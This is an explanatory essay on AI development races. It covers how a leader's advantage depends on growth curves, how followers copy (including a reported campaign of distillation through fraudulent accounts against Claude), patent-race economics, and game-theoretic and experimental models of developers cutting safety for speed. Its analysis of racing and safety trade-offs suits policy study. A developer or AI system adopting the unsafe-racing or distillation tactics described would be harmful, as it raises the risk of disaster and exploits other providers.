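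Now suppose capability equals 1/(months remaining), where the months run until the date on which the formula gives infinity. Capability follows this curve when recalcitrance falls as 1/I. When the leader has 12 months remaining, the follower, three months behind, has 15, so the ratio of their capabilities is 15/12, or 1.25. The ratio rises to 2 when the leader has 3 months remaining and the follower has 6, and to 13 when they have 0.25 and 3.25.

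With linear growth of one unit a month, the leader is always 3 units ahead, but that gap matters less as both totals rise. In the table, the linear leader starts at 12 units, and all three curves use the same dates.

| Growth | Leader's advantage at 12 months remaining | At 3 months | At a quarter of a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.33 times | 1.17 times | 1.14 times |
| Exponential | 1.7 times | 1.7 times | 1.7 times |
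| 1/(months remaining) | 1.25 times | 2 times | 13 times |

The leader's initial advantage is smallest on the curve that ends in a runaway victory, so someone comparing the developers a year before the end would see little reason to worry.

The leader's advantage generally depends on how many doublings fit into its lead. One estimate of its possible size comes from an exchange about *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. In an explosion as fast as the one in AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025, a six-month lead would be worth about a millionfold difference in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), which implies a doubling every nine days. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, guessed that this difference might be like having a thousand times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast.

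Davidson had applied the same mathematics to countries in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). The American economy is about eight times the size of the British one, and will stay so if both grow exponentially at the same rate. If larger economies grow faster, which Davidson thinks plausible once AI can do all work, the larger one eventually produces nearly everything. But the United States has only about a quarter of world output, so if the other three-quarters traded with one another, they would outgrow it. A country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

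Whether one project wins therefore depends heavily on the assumed growth law. A model in which both developers follow the same exponential curve rules out a runaway leader, while a curve that reaches infinity almost guarantees one. With the growth that Ord describes, which is faster than exponential but always finite, the leader's advantage still rises, but the follower has longer to respond. Once growth flattens out, the ratio between the two developers falls back towards 1, so a leader would have to use its advantage before then.

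### How fast the follower can copy

The three curves assume that nothing leaks. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that does its own research and also learns from the leader:

follower's monthly progress = a + δ × G

Here a is the follower's monthly progress from its own research, G is the capability gap, and δ is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader. Suppose the gap is 40 units, and each month the follower gains 1 unit from its own research and 4 units by copying 10% of the gap, for a total of 5. If the leader also advances by 5 units a month, the gap stays at 40 and the follower stays eight months behind.

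If the leader stops, the follower needs 16 months to catch up, twice its eight-month lag, because there is less left to copy as it gets closer. In Gan's main example, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch up with a halted leader. This requires the follower to get 81% of its initial progress from the leader, but the six and twelve months come from a scenario, so the 81% isn't a measurement. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months, because it would have more chips than the leader had at the same stage.

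Under the same equation, if the leader's research and the follower's own research both double in speed but copying doesn't, the gap settles at 80 units and the follower remains eight months behind. If copying doubles in speed too, the gap stays at 40 units and the lag falls to four months. If research stays at its original pace and copying slows by half, the lag doubles to 16 months.

In 2025, Kokotajlo and Davidson disagreed about whether copying would speed up as much as inventing. Kokotajlo argued that people leak, spy and take products apart at human speed, so if the leader's research ran at 100 times the normal pace, rivals would still need months to work out how a new product was made, and it would be obsolete by then. Davidson didn't see why inventing should speed up more than copying, since a copier has clues to start from.

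Kokotajlo had been imagining followers without advanced AI, while Davidson had been imagining followers whose AI was nearly as good as the leader's. Kokotajlo agreed that copying might speed up almost a hundredfold in Davidson's case, and he expected something in between for a follower six months behind. So the size of the lead affects how quickly it leaks away, because a follower only a little behind has good AI to help it copy.

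### What leaks, and how

Published research is the easiest thing to copy, but followers can also learn from smaller disclosures. Davidson points out that OpenAI's announcement of o1 included a graph of how its performance rose with the amount of computing it did before answering, and that the graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. Rivals also make the same discoveries independently. In *How useful is the information you get*, a 2026 post for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck gives the example of the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how best to divide computing power between a larger model and more training data. OpenAI and Anthropic knew about them before DeepMind published them.

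Employees who change companies take what they know with them. Buck says that researchers also occasionally volunteer what seem to be important secrets, and that some companies are good at tracking rumours about their competitors. Spies and hackers can steal secrets too, though Davidson suspects that theft accounts for only a small part of what followers learn. Kokotajlo expects theft to become harder once AI does the research, because very few people will know the secrets.

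A company can also learn from a rival's stronger model without knowing how it was made, by training its own model on that model's answers. This is called distillation, and companies routinely use it on their own models to make cheaper versions. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from an American think tank, raises the total to at least 44.8 million exchanges by including later disclosures, some of which involved Alibaba. MiniMax reportedly switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release.

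The time this saves is harder to estimate. In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory and described distillation as the core of their strategy. The agencies wrote that distillation made the companies' development times "significantly shorter", but didn't say by how many months. They also listed GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3. GPT-5 came out more than six months after R1, so it can only have helped with later versions. SCSP cautions that Chinese companies have made real engineering advances of their own, and that benchmark scores can't separate these from the effects of copying.

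Some catching up may have nothing to do with the leader. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) compares developers' successive models and finds that they improve most in the skills where their predecessors were weakest. But among models that started at the same level, it finds no evidence that those facing a stronger rival improved more. Diminishing returns could explain this pattern, since early gains in any skill tend to be easier, but the data can't establish the cause.

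Distillation works only on models that a follower can use. When a developer releases a model's weights, followers can also run the model on their own machines and build on it directly. Buck notes that models with public weights aren't very far behind closed ones, even though their developers had less computing power and worse data. Many of these models were probably trained on closed models' answers, so their developers may be further behind in research than their models are in scores.

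### What keeps a leader ahead

A leader can prevent distillation by keeping its best model to itself, and its own researchers can still use it. OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after finishing the main stage of training, and it kept the work behind o1 secret for about ten months. Buck thinks a developer would now lose too much to competitors by delaying that long. When Anthropic held back Mythos, it still published the model's test results a month after its staff had started using it.

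A company can avoid exposing its best model to distillation by keeping it private, but it then gives up the money it could earn by selling access. Secrecy also may not protect a lead forever. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that developers with small budgets will eventually approach the frontier as long as the field continues to share some of its progress, though secrets could slow them down a lot. During a fast takeoff, they may not get close in time.

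Computing power is much harder to copy than an idea. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studies 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It uses scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to estimate how much of each model's performance came from its training compute, from progress shared by the whole field, and from its developer's own methods. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance. The best model's training compute grew about 5,000-fold over the period, whereas shared progress reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of only 7.5.

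Private methods mattered more for smaller models, where the most efficient developers needed up to 61 times less compute than others. But efficiency varied about fortyfold between models from the same company, which suggests that even a company with good methods can't reliably repeat its best results. The data end soon after the first reasoning models appeared, and private methods may have become more important since. If the result still holds, a leader with more chips has a longer-lasting advantage than one with better ideas.

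A head start depends on how much computing power a single project can use. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, estimated in *Why America Wins* that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced computing power, OpenAI 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. A country with fewer chips overall could therefore catch up or even lead by concentrating them in one project.

Chips cost money, so revenue can turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, which summarises a report for the research organisation RAND, describes a model of two competing blocs. The leader's advantage can grow because better AI speeds up AI research, wider use produces data that improves the leader's AI, or income pays for more chips. In 40–60% of 4,000 simulations, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's and the gap was still widening. These percentages depend on which combinations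 of assumptions the modeller chose to run, so they aren't probabilities.

Faster AI research played a part in 96% of the runs that ended this way. In the other 82 runs, the leader reached the same outcome without it, almost always by reinvesting its income in chips. Reinvestment could produce this outcome even when the technology spread fairly freely. When the follower restricted the leader's research and access to chips once the leader's income was five times its own, it prevented the outcome in more than 90% of the cases driven by investment, but in only 12% of those driven by faster AI research.

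### How much insiders know

Buck tried to estimate how much of what AI companies know stays inside them. He imagined a crystal ball that showed him everything he would otherwise learn later from publications and rumours, and asked how far ahead it would have to see to be as useful to him as a job at a company like OpenAI or Anthropic. His answer was about two and a half months, close to the median view of the company employees he had asked.

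Buck chose such a short time for several reasons. Companies now release most models soon after testing them, and employees don't learn much about what other companies are doing. Employees don't see everything inside their own company either, though Buck thinks a technical employee knows more than half of what the chief executive knows and an outsider like him doesn't. He also thinks few secrets about algorithms have mattered much for safety. Employees' main advantage is knowing how their company trains models to behave well, what goes wrong, and how managers respond.

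Buck was asking what would help him make AI safer, so his figure of two and a half months is not an estimate of one company's lead over another. A rival trying to build the same model would need details that Buck can ignore, and the chips to use them. He is also unusually well connected, so most outsiders are further behind.

He expects the insiders' advantage to shrink at first, as competition forces companies to release models sooner, and then perhaps to grow much larger. If AI sped up one company's research enough to put it clearly ahead, that company would have less reason to release its best models, and the rumours might stop too. By then, two months of private knowledge would cover far more progress than it does today.

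## Whether more competitors make research faster

Competition can make companies release models sooner without making their research any faster. If a company starts holding back finished models for one month instead of seven, perhaps partly by cutting safety tests, each model still takes as long to build. To see whether rivalry speeds up research, we'd have to compare several competing developers with a single developer that has as much money, chips and people as they have in total. Competitors have more reason to work hard, but they divide their resources, repeat one another's experiments and keep useful results secret.

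Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1970s, mostly with models of patent races, in which several firms try to make the same discovery and only the first to succeed gets the prize.

### Buying a chance of success

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, imagined n identical firms that each pay for their research at the start. The more a firm pays, the higher its success rate h, which is its chance per year of making the discovery if nobody has made it yet. The firms' luck is independent, so their success rates add up:

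expected time to first success = 1 / (n × h)

If each firm has a success rate of 0.2 a year, or roughly a one-in-five chance each year, a single firm takes five years on average to succeed. With two firms, the average time to the first success is two and a half years, and with four it is one and a quarter.

However, four firms in this example also have four times as much money as one. If they had to share one firm's budget, the result would depend on how the success rate rises with spending. Suppose a firm has to quadruple its spending to double its success rate. Each of the four firms, with a quarter of the budget, would then have half the single firm's success rate, so together they would have twice its rate and need half the time. But if research only works above some minimum scale, all four might be too small, and the single firm would be faster. Loury allowed for both possibilities by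 assuming that returns to spending may rise at first but eventually diminish.

Firms also adjust their spending to the number of rivals. Loury found that each firm spends less when it has more rivals, because it is less likely to win. The discovery still comes sooner, because the extra firms more than make up for the lower spending by each one. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, changed one assumption, so that firms pay for most of their research as they go and stop paying once somebody succeeds. They found that each firm then spends more when it has more rivals.

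In Loury's model, a new rival makes a firm less likely to win but doesn't reduce its costs, because the firm has already committed the money. In Lee and Wilde's model, a new rival also shortens the race, so a firm that raises its yearly spending pays the higher amount for less time. A firm that saves money by going slowly is also more likely to lose the prize. Both effects make faster research more attractive.

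The table sets each firm's success rate at 0.1 times the square root of its spending and leaves out interest. The prize is 32 in Loury's model and 60 in Lee and Wilde's, so that with two firms, each firm has the same success rate in both models.

| | Two firms | Four firms |
|---|---|---|
| Loury: spending per firm | 4 in total | 3 in total |
| Loury: expected time to discovery | 2.5 years | 1.4 years |
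| Lee and Wilde: spending per firm | 4 a year | 6.6 a year |
| Lee and Wilde: expected time to discovery | 2.5 years | 1.0 years |

In both models, more competitors bring the discovery forward, but at a high cost. The firms spend more than would be best for society, because part of what a firm gains by coming first is what its rivals lose.

### Close rivals and distant ones

In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues objected that these models don't really describe races, because no firm can get ahead. In the models, a firm that has worked for ten years without success is no more likely to succeed next year than one that has just started.

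In one model, two firms must each complete a number of steps. In each period a firm can rest, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost. It learns what its rival did only after the period ends. Suppose the prize is worth 20, one step costs 1, two steps in the same period cost 3, and both firms have four steps to go. A firm on its own would take one step at a time, finishing after four periods and spending 4. Two firms that are level both take two steps at a time, so they finish in half the time but spend 6 each, for a total of 12, three times what the single firm spends.

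But once a firm falls two or more steps behind, it gives up, and the leader slows to the cheaper pace. From then on, research is no faster than if the second firm had never entered. Even a one-step gap can be enough. If the leader has three steps left and the follower has four, the follower gives up immediately eight times out of nine. A larger prize makes close rivals keep up the fast pace for longer, but it has no effect once the gap reaches two steps.

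The follower stays in the race only if it has some chance of overtaking the leader. It can catch up in this model because the leader doesn't see it speeding up until the period is over. As this delay shrinks towards zero, the follower always drops out, however small the leader's head start. Secrecy can therefore make research faster by keeping a second firm in the race, although it also stops the firms from using each other's results. Luck can have the same effect in another version of the model, where the race has two stages and a follower that makes the first breakthrough early can jump ahead.

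In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), Harris and Vickers found that the winner often behaves exactly as it would without a rival. Their model in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987) adds uncertainty about how quickly research succeeds. In that model, the leader works harder than the follower, and efforts increase as the gap narrows. In *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1987), Grossman and Shapiro found much the same in a two-stage race.

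But followers don't always work less. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006), a survey of research on competition and innovation, describes a model by the economist Ulrich Doraszelski in which a firm's past research keeps giving it a chance of success even if it cuts its spending. The leader can then spend less and rely on what it already knows, while the follower works harder to catch up. If each extra bit of experience adds less than the last, the follower always spends more than the leader. So whether a distant rival gives up depends a lot on how much a developer's past research still helps it.

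### A race with no finishing line

A patent race ends with one discovery, but AI developers keep releasing better models. The closest economic model is probably in *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000). It has two firms in each industry and an endless series of advances, each of which reduces a firm's production costs by the same percentage. A firm that is behind has to catch up before it can take the lead.

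A follower's success doesn't move the frontier, so only the leader is trying to advance it when one of the two firms is ahead, whereas both are when they are level. If every firm worked equally hard, the frontier would therefore move twice as fast when the firms were level. Level firms usually work harder as well, because they compete away much of each other's profit and the first to pull ahead escapes this.

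Copying makes pulling ahead less profitable, because the lead ends sooner, but it also brings the firms level more often. The table shows how these effects combine in the simplest version of the model, in which a firm one step ahead stops doing research until its rival catches up. For illustration, it uses a discount rate of 5% a year and assumes that pulling ahead raises profit by twice as much as catching up does.

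| Follower's yearly chance of catching up by copying alone, as a rate | Yearly success rate of each firm when level | Share of time the firms are level | Frontier advances per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 22% | 0.26 |
| 0.4 | 0.33 | 47% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 91% | 0.17 |

Moderate copying makes the frontier advance faster, even though each firm tries less hard, because the firms are level with each other about twice as often. When copying is very easy, they are nearly always level, but neither has much reason to pull ahead.

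Some evidence from outside AI supports this pattern. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues found in *Competition and Innovation* that innovation first rises and then falls as competition increases. They explain this by saying that competition makes evenly matched firms try harder but discourages firms that are behind. Gilbert's survey found little evidence that monopolies are better at developing new products, but modest evidence that large firms gain more from better production methods because they can apply them to more output.

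These results don't show how a fifth or sixth AI developer would affect the pace of research. In the model by Aghion, Harris and colleagues, "more competition" means that the two firms' products become closer substitutes, and the number of firms stays at two. A new developer might speed up progress at the frontier considerably if it is nearly level with the leader, but might have no effect if it is far behind the others.

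### One merged project or several

If all the leading developers merged, the merged company would have less reason to hurry. If it earns 60 a year from its present product and would earn 100 from a better replacement, it gains only 40 by switching. A newcomer with nothing to replace could gain the full 100. Gilbert describes this as an old result by the economist Kenneth Arrow, and notes that it can reverse if newcomers threaten the monopoly. A monopolist that would lose its 60 to a rival has a strong reason to develop the better product first.

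On the other hand, a merged company could run four separate teams and try as many approaches as four competitors could, provided its managers are willing to back ideas they don't believe in. It also needs to do each experiment only once. Suppose four developers have 25 units of research capacity each, and each uses 10 of them on experiments that all the others are doing too. Together they do 70 units of distinct research, while a merged company could do 100. To match it, the four would need 130 units between them.

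Rivalry might well raise spending, but more spending doesn't always buy more research. If chip factories are already working at full capacity, developers that bid against one another mostly push up the price of chips. Bidding for experienced researchers likewise mostly pushes up salaries, at least until new ones have had time to train.

Merging would also let developers combine their chips for a single training run. If four equal developers merged, their largest run could use four times the computing power, which is two doublings. At the 2012–2020 pace of one doubling every six months, that is a one-time gain of a year. If the merged project then faced less pressure to expand, and its largest run doubled only every nine months, each of the four would have caught up with it after three years by staying separate and keeping the six-month pace.

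The answer therefore depends on how long takeoff lasts. If it lasts a few months, the computing power and knowledge a project can combine at the start probably matter more than the growth rivalry would have spurred. If it lasts a decade, a small difference in growth could easily outweigh the initial advantage. Mergers have an extra benefit if AI already does much of the research, because sharing strengthens feedback in Burtsev's model and a merger is the most complete form of sharing.

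Grossman and Shapiro also considered joint ventures, in which firms coordinate their early research and share the results. This avoids some duplication, and the firms may still have a reason to compete at later stages.

It is hard to tell how much of today's spending on AI comes from rivalry. Developers without competitors would also invest more as their products became more valuable, so rising budgets alone don't show that a race is responsible. A better test is whether a leader slows down when its rivals fall back, as it should if the 1983 model is right. If it keeps spending at the same rate, the pressure probably comes from customers, investors or its own ambitions.

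### When research speeds up research

Drew Fudenberg, who had worked on the 1983 model, returned to the subject in 2026 with two papers about AI. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two developers advance at the same fixed speed until they stop. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), they can choose any speed up to a fixed maximum, with no direct penalty for going faster. Rivalry can push the developers to their maximum speed but can't raise it. A fixed maximum is reasonable for studying when developers would hold back to avoid a disaster, but a model that assumes one can't show how fast the research could go.

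None of the older models contains recursive self-improvement, though they let firms choose how much to spend, and some let firms learn from experience. In the first model of the 1983 paper, for example, a firm that has worked on a problem for longer is more likely to solve it, but that experience helps with only one discovery, which ends the race. In the step-by-step model, firms keep making advances forever, but an advance never makes the next one easier to find.

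Suppose instead that each advance doubled the success rate of the firm that made it. A firm that started at 0.2 advances a year would expect to wait 5 years for its first advance, 2.5 for the second and 1.25 for the third. It would speed up even without a rival. But if competition brought the first advance forward by two years, all the later ones would come two years earlier too.

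## Giving up safety for speed: the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

In the patent-race models, a firm that wants a discovery sooner usually has to spend more on research. An AI developer could also save time by doing less safety work, at the risk of causing a disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. The report appeared in *AI & Society* in 2016, and many later models of AI races build on it.

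### The teams and their choice

In the model, several teams race to build the first AI. Each has a capability c, its skill at building AI, which is a random number between 0 and µ. Every value in that range is equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so

score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds the first AI. It succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

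The number µ determines how much skill counts compared with risk-taking. If µ is 0.1, a team with no skill at all can beat the most skilled team by setting its safety level just over 0.1 lower than that team's. If µ is 10, cutting safety rarely changes who wins.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. Enmity, e, is how much a team minds a rival's safe win. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

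Armstrong and colleagues assume that the teams end up in a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team could do better by changing only its own. They suggest that teams might reach it gradually, each cutting its safety a little in response to the others' cuts.

### What the teams know

In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when organisations knew their own resources but not how hard AI was to build.

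If two teams with µ = 1 and enmity of 1 both start at full safety, a team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about 0.01. Winning is worth 1 more to it than losing, so it gains 0.01. The cut also makes its AI more dangerous, but it loses only 0.005 from this, because the added danger matters only in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. Both teams therefore keep cutting until their safety is 0.5. At that point a further cut gains only 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, which equals the loss.

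In general, each unit of safety a team gives up brings a gain of s × e / µ and a loss of 1/2, so each team chooses s = µ / (2e), up to a maximum of 1. With n teams, the loss is 1/n and the chosen safety level is s = µ / (ne), again up to 1. Adding teams makes each one less likely to win, so each has less to lose by being careless.

The safety cuts don't help either team, since each still wins half the time. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a payoff formula that combines a team's payoffs from winning and from losing. By this formula, each team's expected payoff in the example falls from 0.5 at full safety to 0.25.

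Now suppose each team knows its own capability x but not its rival's, and both set their safety at the same fraction a of their capability. A small cut d in safety lets a team beat a rival whose capability is up to d / (1 − a) above its own, which raises its chance of winning by d / ((1 − a) × µ). Each extra win is worth a × x × e to the team. The cut also lowers the team's expected payoff by d × x / µ, because the team would have won without it with probability x / µ and now wins less safely. The gain and the loss are equal when a = 1 / (1 + e). With enmity of 1, a team with capability 0.8 therefore chooses a safety level of 0.4, and a team with capability 0.2 chooses 0.1. The weaker team takes more risk because it would seldom win without the cut.

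If all teams know each other's capabilities, only the gap between the best two matters. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead in capability, enmity is 0.5, and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.7. The second team could win with a safety level just under 0.4, for a payoff of almost 0.4, but letting the leader win would give it 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, so it would overtake. To prevent this, the leader has to reduce its safety to 0.6, where the second team gets 0.3 either way. In general, the winner's safety is the gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

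For two teams, averaging over all possible capabilities gives these results:

| What the teams know | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster | Valid while µ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | µ / 2e | 1 − µ / 2e | 2e |
| Only their own | x / (1 + e) | 1 − 2µ / (3 × (1 + e)) | 1 + e |
| Everyone's | gap / e | 1 − µ / 3e | e |

For larger µ, some winners reach full safety and the formulas for the risk are longer. At these values of µ, the risk is zero if no team knows any capabilities, including its own.

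### Why knowing more can be dangerous

The next table starts from two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ = 1. Each later row changes only one of these three values.

| | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| µ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

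Nobody has measured enmity or µ for real AI developers, so these percentages aren't forecasts. But in the model, lower enmity and more weight on skill always reduce the risk, and extra teams usually increase it. Extra teams can reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. With enmity of 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because a larger group is more likely to include a skilled team that can win safely.

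The race is safest when the teams know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities. A team that doesn't know its capability has to choose one level of safety for every capability it might have, including those high enough to let it win while being careful. If it learns that its capability is low, it has little to lose by taking risks.

Learning about rivals creates a different danger. Two strong teams may discover they are almost level, and then neither can take many precautions without falling behind. As skill becomes more important, this danger fades more slowly than the danger from weak teams. A weak team can win only if its rival is weak too, so doubling µ from 2 to 4 cuts that risk to a quarter, while the risk from close races falls only from 42% to 23%.

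Armstrong and colleagues therefore called information a hazard. But developers might become more careful as they learn how capable their systems are, especially if their managers conclude that the work has become dangerous. The model leaves this out, because a developer who learns its own capability learns only about its chances of winning.

### When luck can decide the race

The highest score always wins in the 2013 model, so even a tiny cut in safety can decide a close race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the model but added luck. In their version, with two states competing,

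chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

where the lead is the difference between the two scores and m is what they call decisiveness. With a lead of 0.5, a state wins 62% of the time if m is 1 and over 99% of the time if m is 10.

They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to succeed. Knowing nothing is still at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability, but learning about the rival can now make the race safer. In their main example, with enmity of 0.9 and µ = 1.44, public information was more dangerous than private information only when m was above about 6. Below that, even closely matched states gained little from a small cut in safety, and states that could see they were far apart competed less.

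It is hard to say how decisive AI races are. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be less decisive when researchers are still searching for an idea that works, and more decisive when a new technology improves on an existing one. By that reasoning, a race to train a larger version of a known model would be more decisive than a race to find a new method.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman illustrate the effects of information with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the United States, believing it was behind, built its own quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, showed the Americans that the Soviets really were slightly ahead in space, and they sped up their own satellite programme. These examples fit the theory but are weak evidence for it, because they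 were chosen as illustrations and show more about how fast states built things than about how many precautions they gave up.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's safety affect the chance of disaster, as it would if both sides tested dangerous systems before the race ended. This made the race more dangerous. Each side's precautions still slow it down, but some of the benefit now goes to its rival. If both sides' precautions count equally, enmity is 1 and neither side knows any capabilities, each chooses half as much safety as before.

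### One prize and no dates

In the 2013 model, the race ends when the first AI is built. This assumption makes sense only if takeoff is short compared with the winner's lead. In a longer takeoff, several projects could each cause a disaster.

Takeoff speed enters the model only through this assumption that the winner takes all. Enmity could also represent takeoff speed, since a team has more to fear from coming second if the winner will soon be far ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly expect enmity to be high when a technology would greatly increase the winner's power. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a more recent two-player model in which the same term explicitly measures the size of the winner's advantage.

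On this reading, a slower takeoff reduces enmity, which makes teams more careful, but it also makes the risk depend on the loser's precautions as well as the winner's. For two teams with µ = 1 that know neither their own capability nor the other's, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 reduces the risk from 50% to zero if only the winner can cause a disaster. If the risk depends equally on both teams' precautions, it is still 25%.

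The model can't show whether racing makes AI arrive sooner, because it contains no dates. If both teams cut their safety by 0.5, both scores rise by 0.5 and the same team wins, but the model doesn't convert half a point into months. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) includes dates and AI that speeds up research. Its main scenario assumes that three competing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan's model implies that a common limit on how much computing power they use for research would stretch this to 69 months.

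Teams in the 2013 model also choose only once. As Fudenberg and Koh point out, they can't observe their rivals or coordinate as the race goes on, both of which matter a great deal in models where developers can stop. They can't raise money or hire people to become more capable either, so they can improve their score only by giving up safety.

The model probably makes the trade-off too strict by assuming that every precaution slows a developer at the same rate. Testing can delay a release, but an AI that reliably follows instructions is also easier to sell and more useful to the researchers building its successor. A developer whose products cause accidents may also lose customers. Where these benefits outweigh the delay, competition gives a developer a reason to do more safety work.

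### A race with many rounds

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) divides the race into a fixed number of steps. In each round, a developer either follows safety procedures, which costs money, or skips them and works faster, for example at 1.5 times the speed. Developers earn some income every round, and the first to finish wins a large prize. Skipping safety procedures can lead to a setback that wipes out the developer's own earnings, and the chance of this rises with the share of rounds in which it skipped them.

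The paper uses evolutionary game theory, in which players copy strategies that have earned others more instead of calculating the best one. In the model, some developers are always safe, some never are, and others start out safe and then copy what their rival did in the previous round.

The result depends on how long the race is. In one setting, the final prize is 10,000 and the developers share an income of 4 per round. If the race takes 100 steps, the prize is worth 100 per step, so finishing first matters far more than income along the way. If it takes a million steps, the prize is worth 0.01 per step, and developers mostly stay safe because a setback would cost them their steady income.

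In the short race, developers finish 1.5 times as fast if everyone is unsafe, but each keeps its winnings only if it avoids a setback. Everyone would therefore do better by being safe if the chance of a setback is above 1 − 1/1.5, or 33%. But an unsafe developer always beats a safe one to the prize, so copying spreads safe behaviour only if the risk is above 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or 78%. Between 33% and 78% there is a dilemma, because developers end up unsafe even though all would be better off safe. Adding more developers widens this range, because it becomes more likely that at least one is unsafe.

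Below 33%, Han and colleagues conclude that requiring safety would do harm, and for some long races they recommend encouraging developers to take more risks. But they measure welfare by the developers' average payoff, which leaves out the harm a setback does to everyone else. This is also true of the version in which all the developers in the race share a setback.

Unlike in the 2013 model, competition can make the race finish sooner in this one. A race of 100 steps takes 100 rounds if everyone works safely and about 67 if nobody does. However, the hundredth step takes as long as the first, since AI never helps with the research. The paper also acknowledges that unsafe work could slow progress, for instance by making people lose trust in AI, but its model doesn't include this.

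### An experiment on falling behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a version of this game online. They recruited 471 participants, of whom 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules.

Participants played in pairs, each representing a company. In every round both chose Safe or Unsafe without seeing the other's choice. Safe moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in each round. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each, while an Unsafe player facing a Safe one earned 2.4 and left the other with 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied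 players split the prize.

A winner or tied player could then lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. In the three groups, 97, 104 and 139 people finished. Each player could expect 59 units if both always played Safe. If both always played Unsafe, each could expect 61 units at a maximum risk of 10%, but only 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%.

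Neither of the two main preregistered predictions came true. The first was that people would play Safe more often with a 90% maximum risk than with 60%, but they played Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups, with a negligible difference of 0.03 standard deviations. The second was that people's attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, would predict how they played, but it didn't. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing that people didn't behave as the original model predicted. That group played Unsafe 64% of the time, about a third of a standard deviation more than the other groups.

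The clearest other pattern was that people responded to their opponent. If the opponent had just played Unsafe, a person's odds of playing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high, enough to turn a 50% chance into 70%. People who played Unsafe in the first round were also somewhat more likely to do so later.

The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when first-round choices were excluded (p = 0.113). Among people who had just played Unsafe themselves, the estimates suggest that leaders were slightly more likely to play Unsafe again. Across all these situations combined, being ahead was associated with slightly more Unsafe play, but the effect was not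 significant.

Playing Unsafe moves people forward, so it is hard to separate the effect of being ahead from the reason someone got there. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that winners in the experiment played Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. The rules also gave followers a reason to gamble, since a player who finished behind could never suffer a setback, whereas a real developer can have an accident while in second place.

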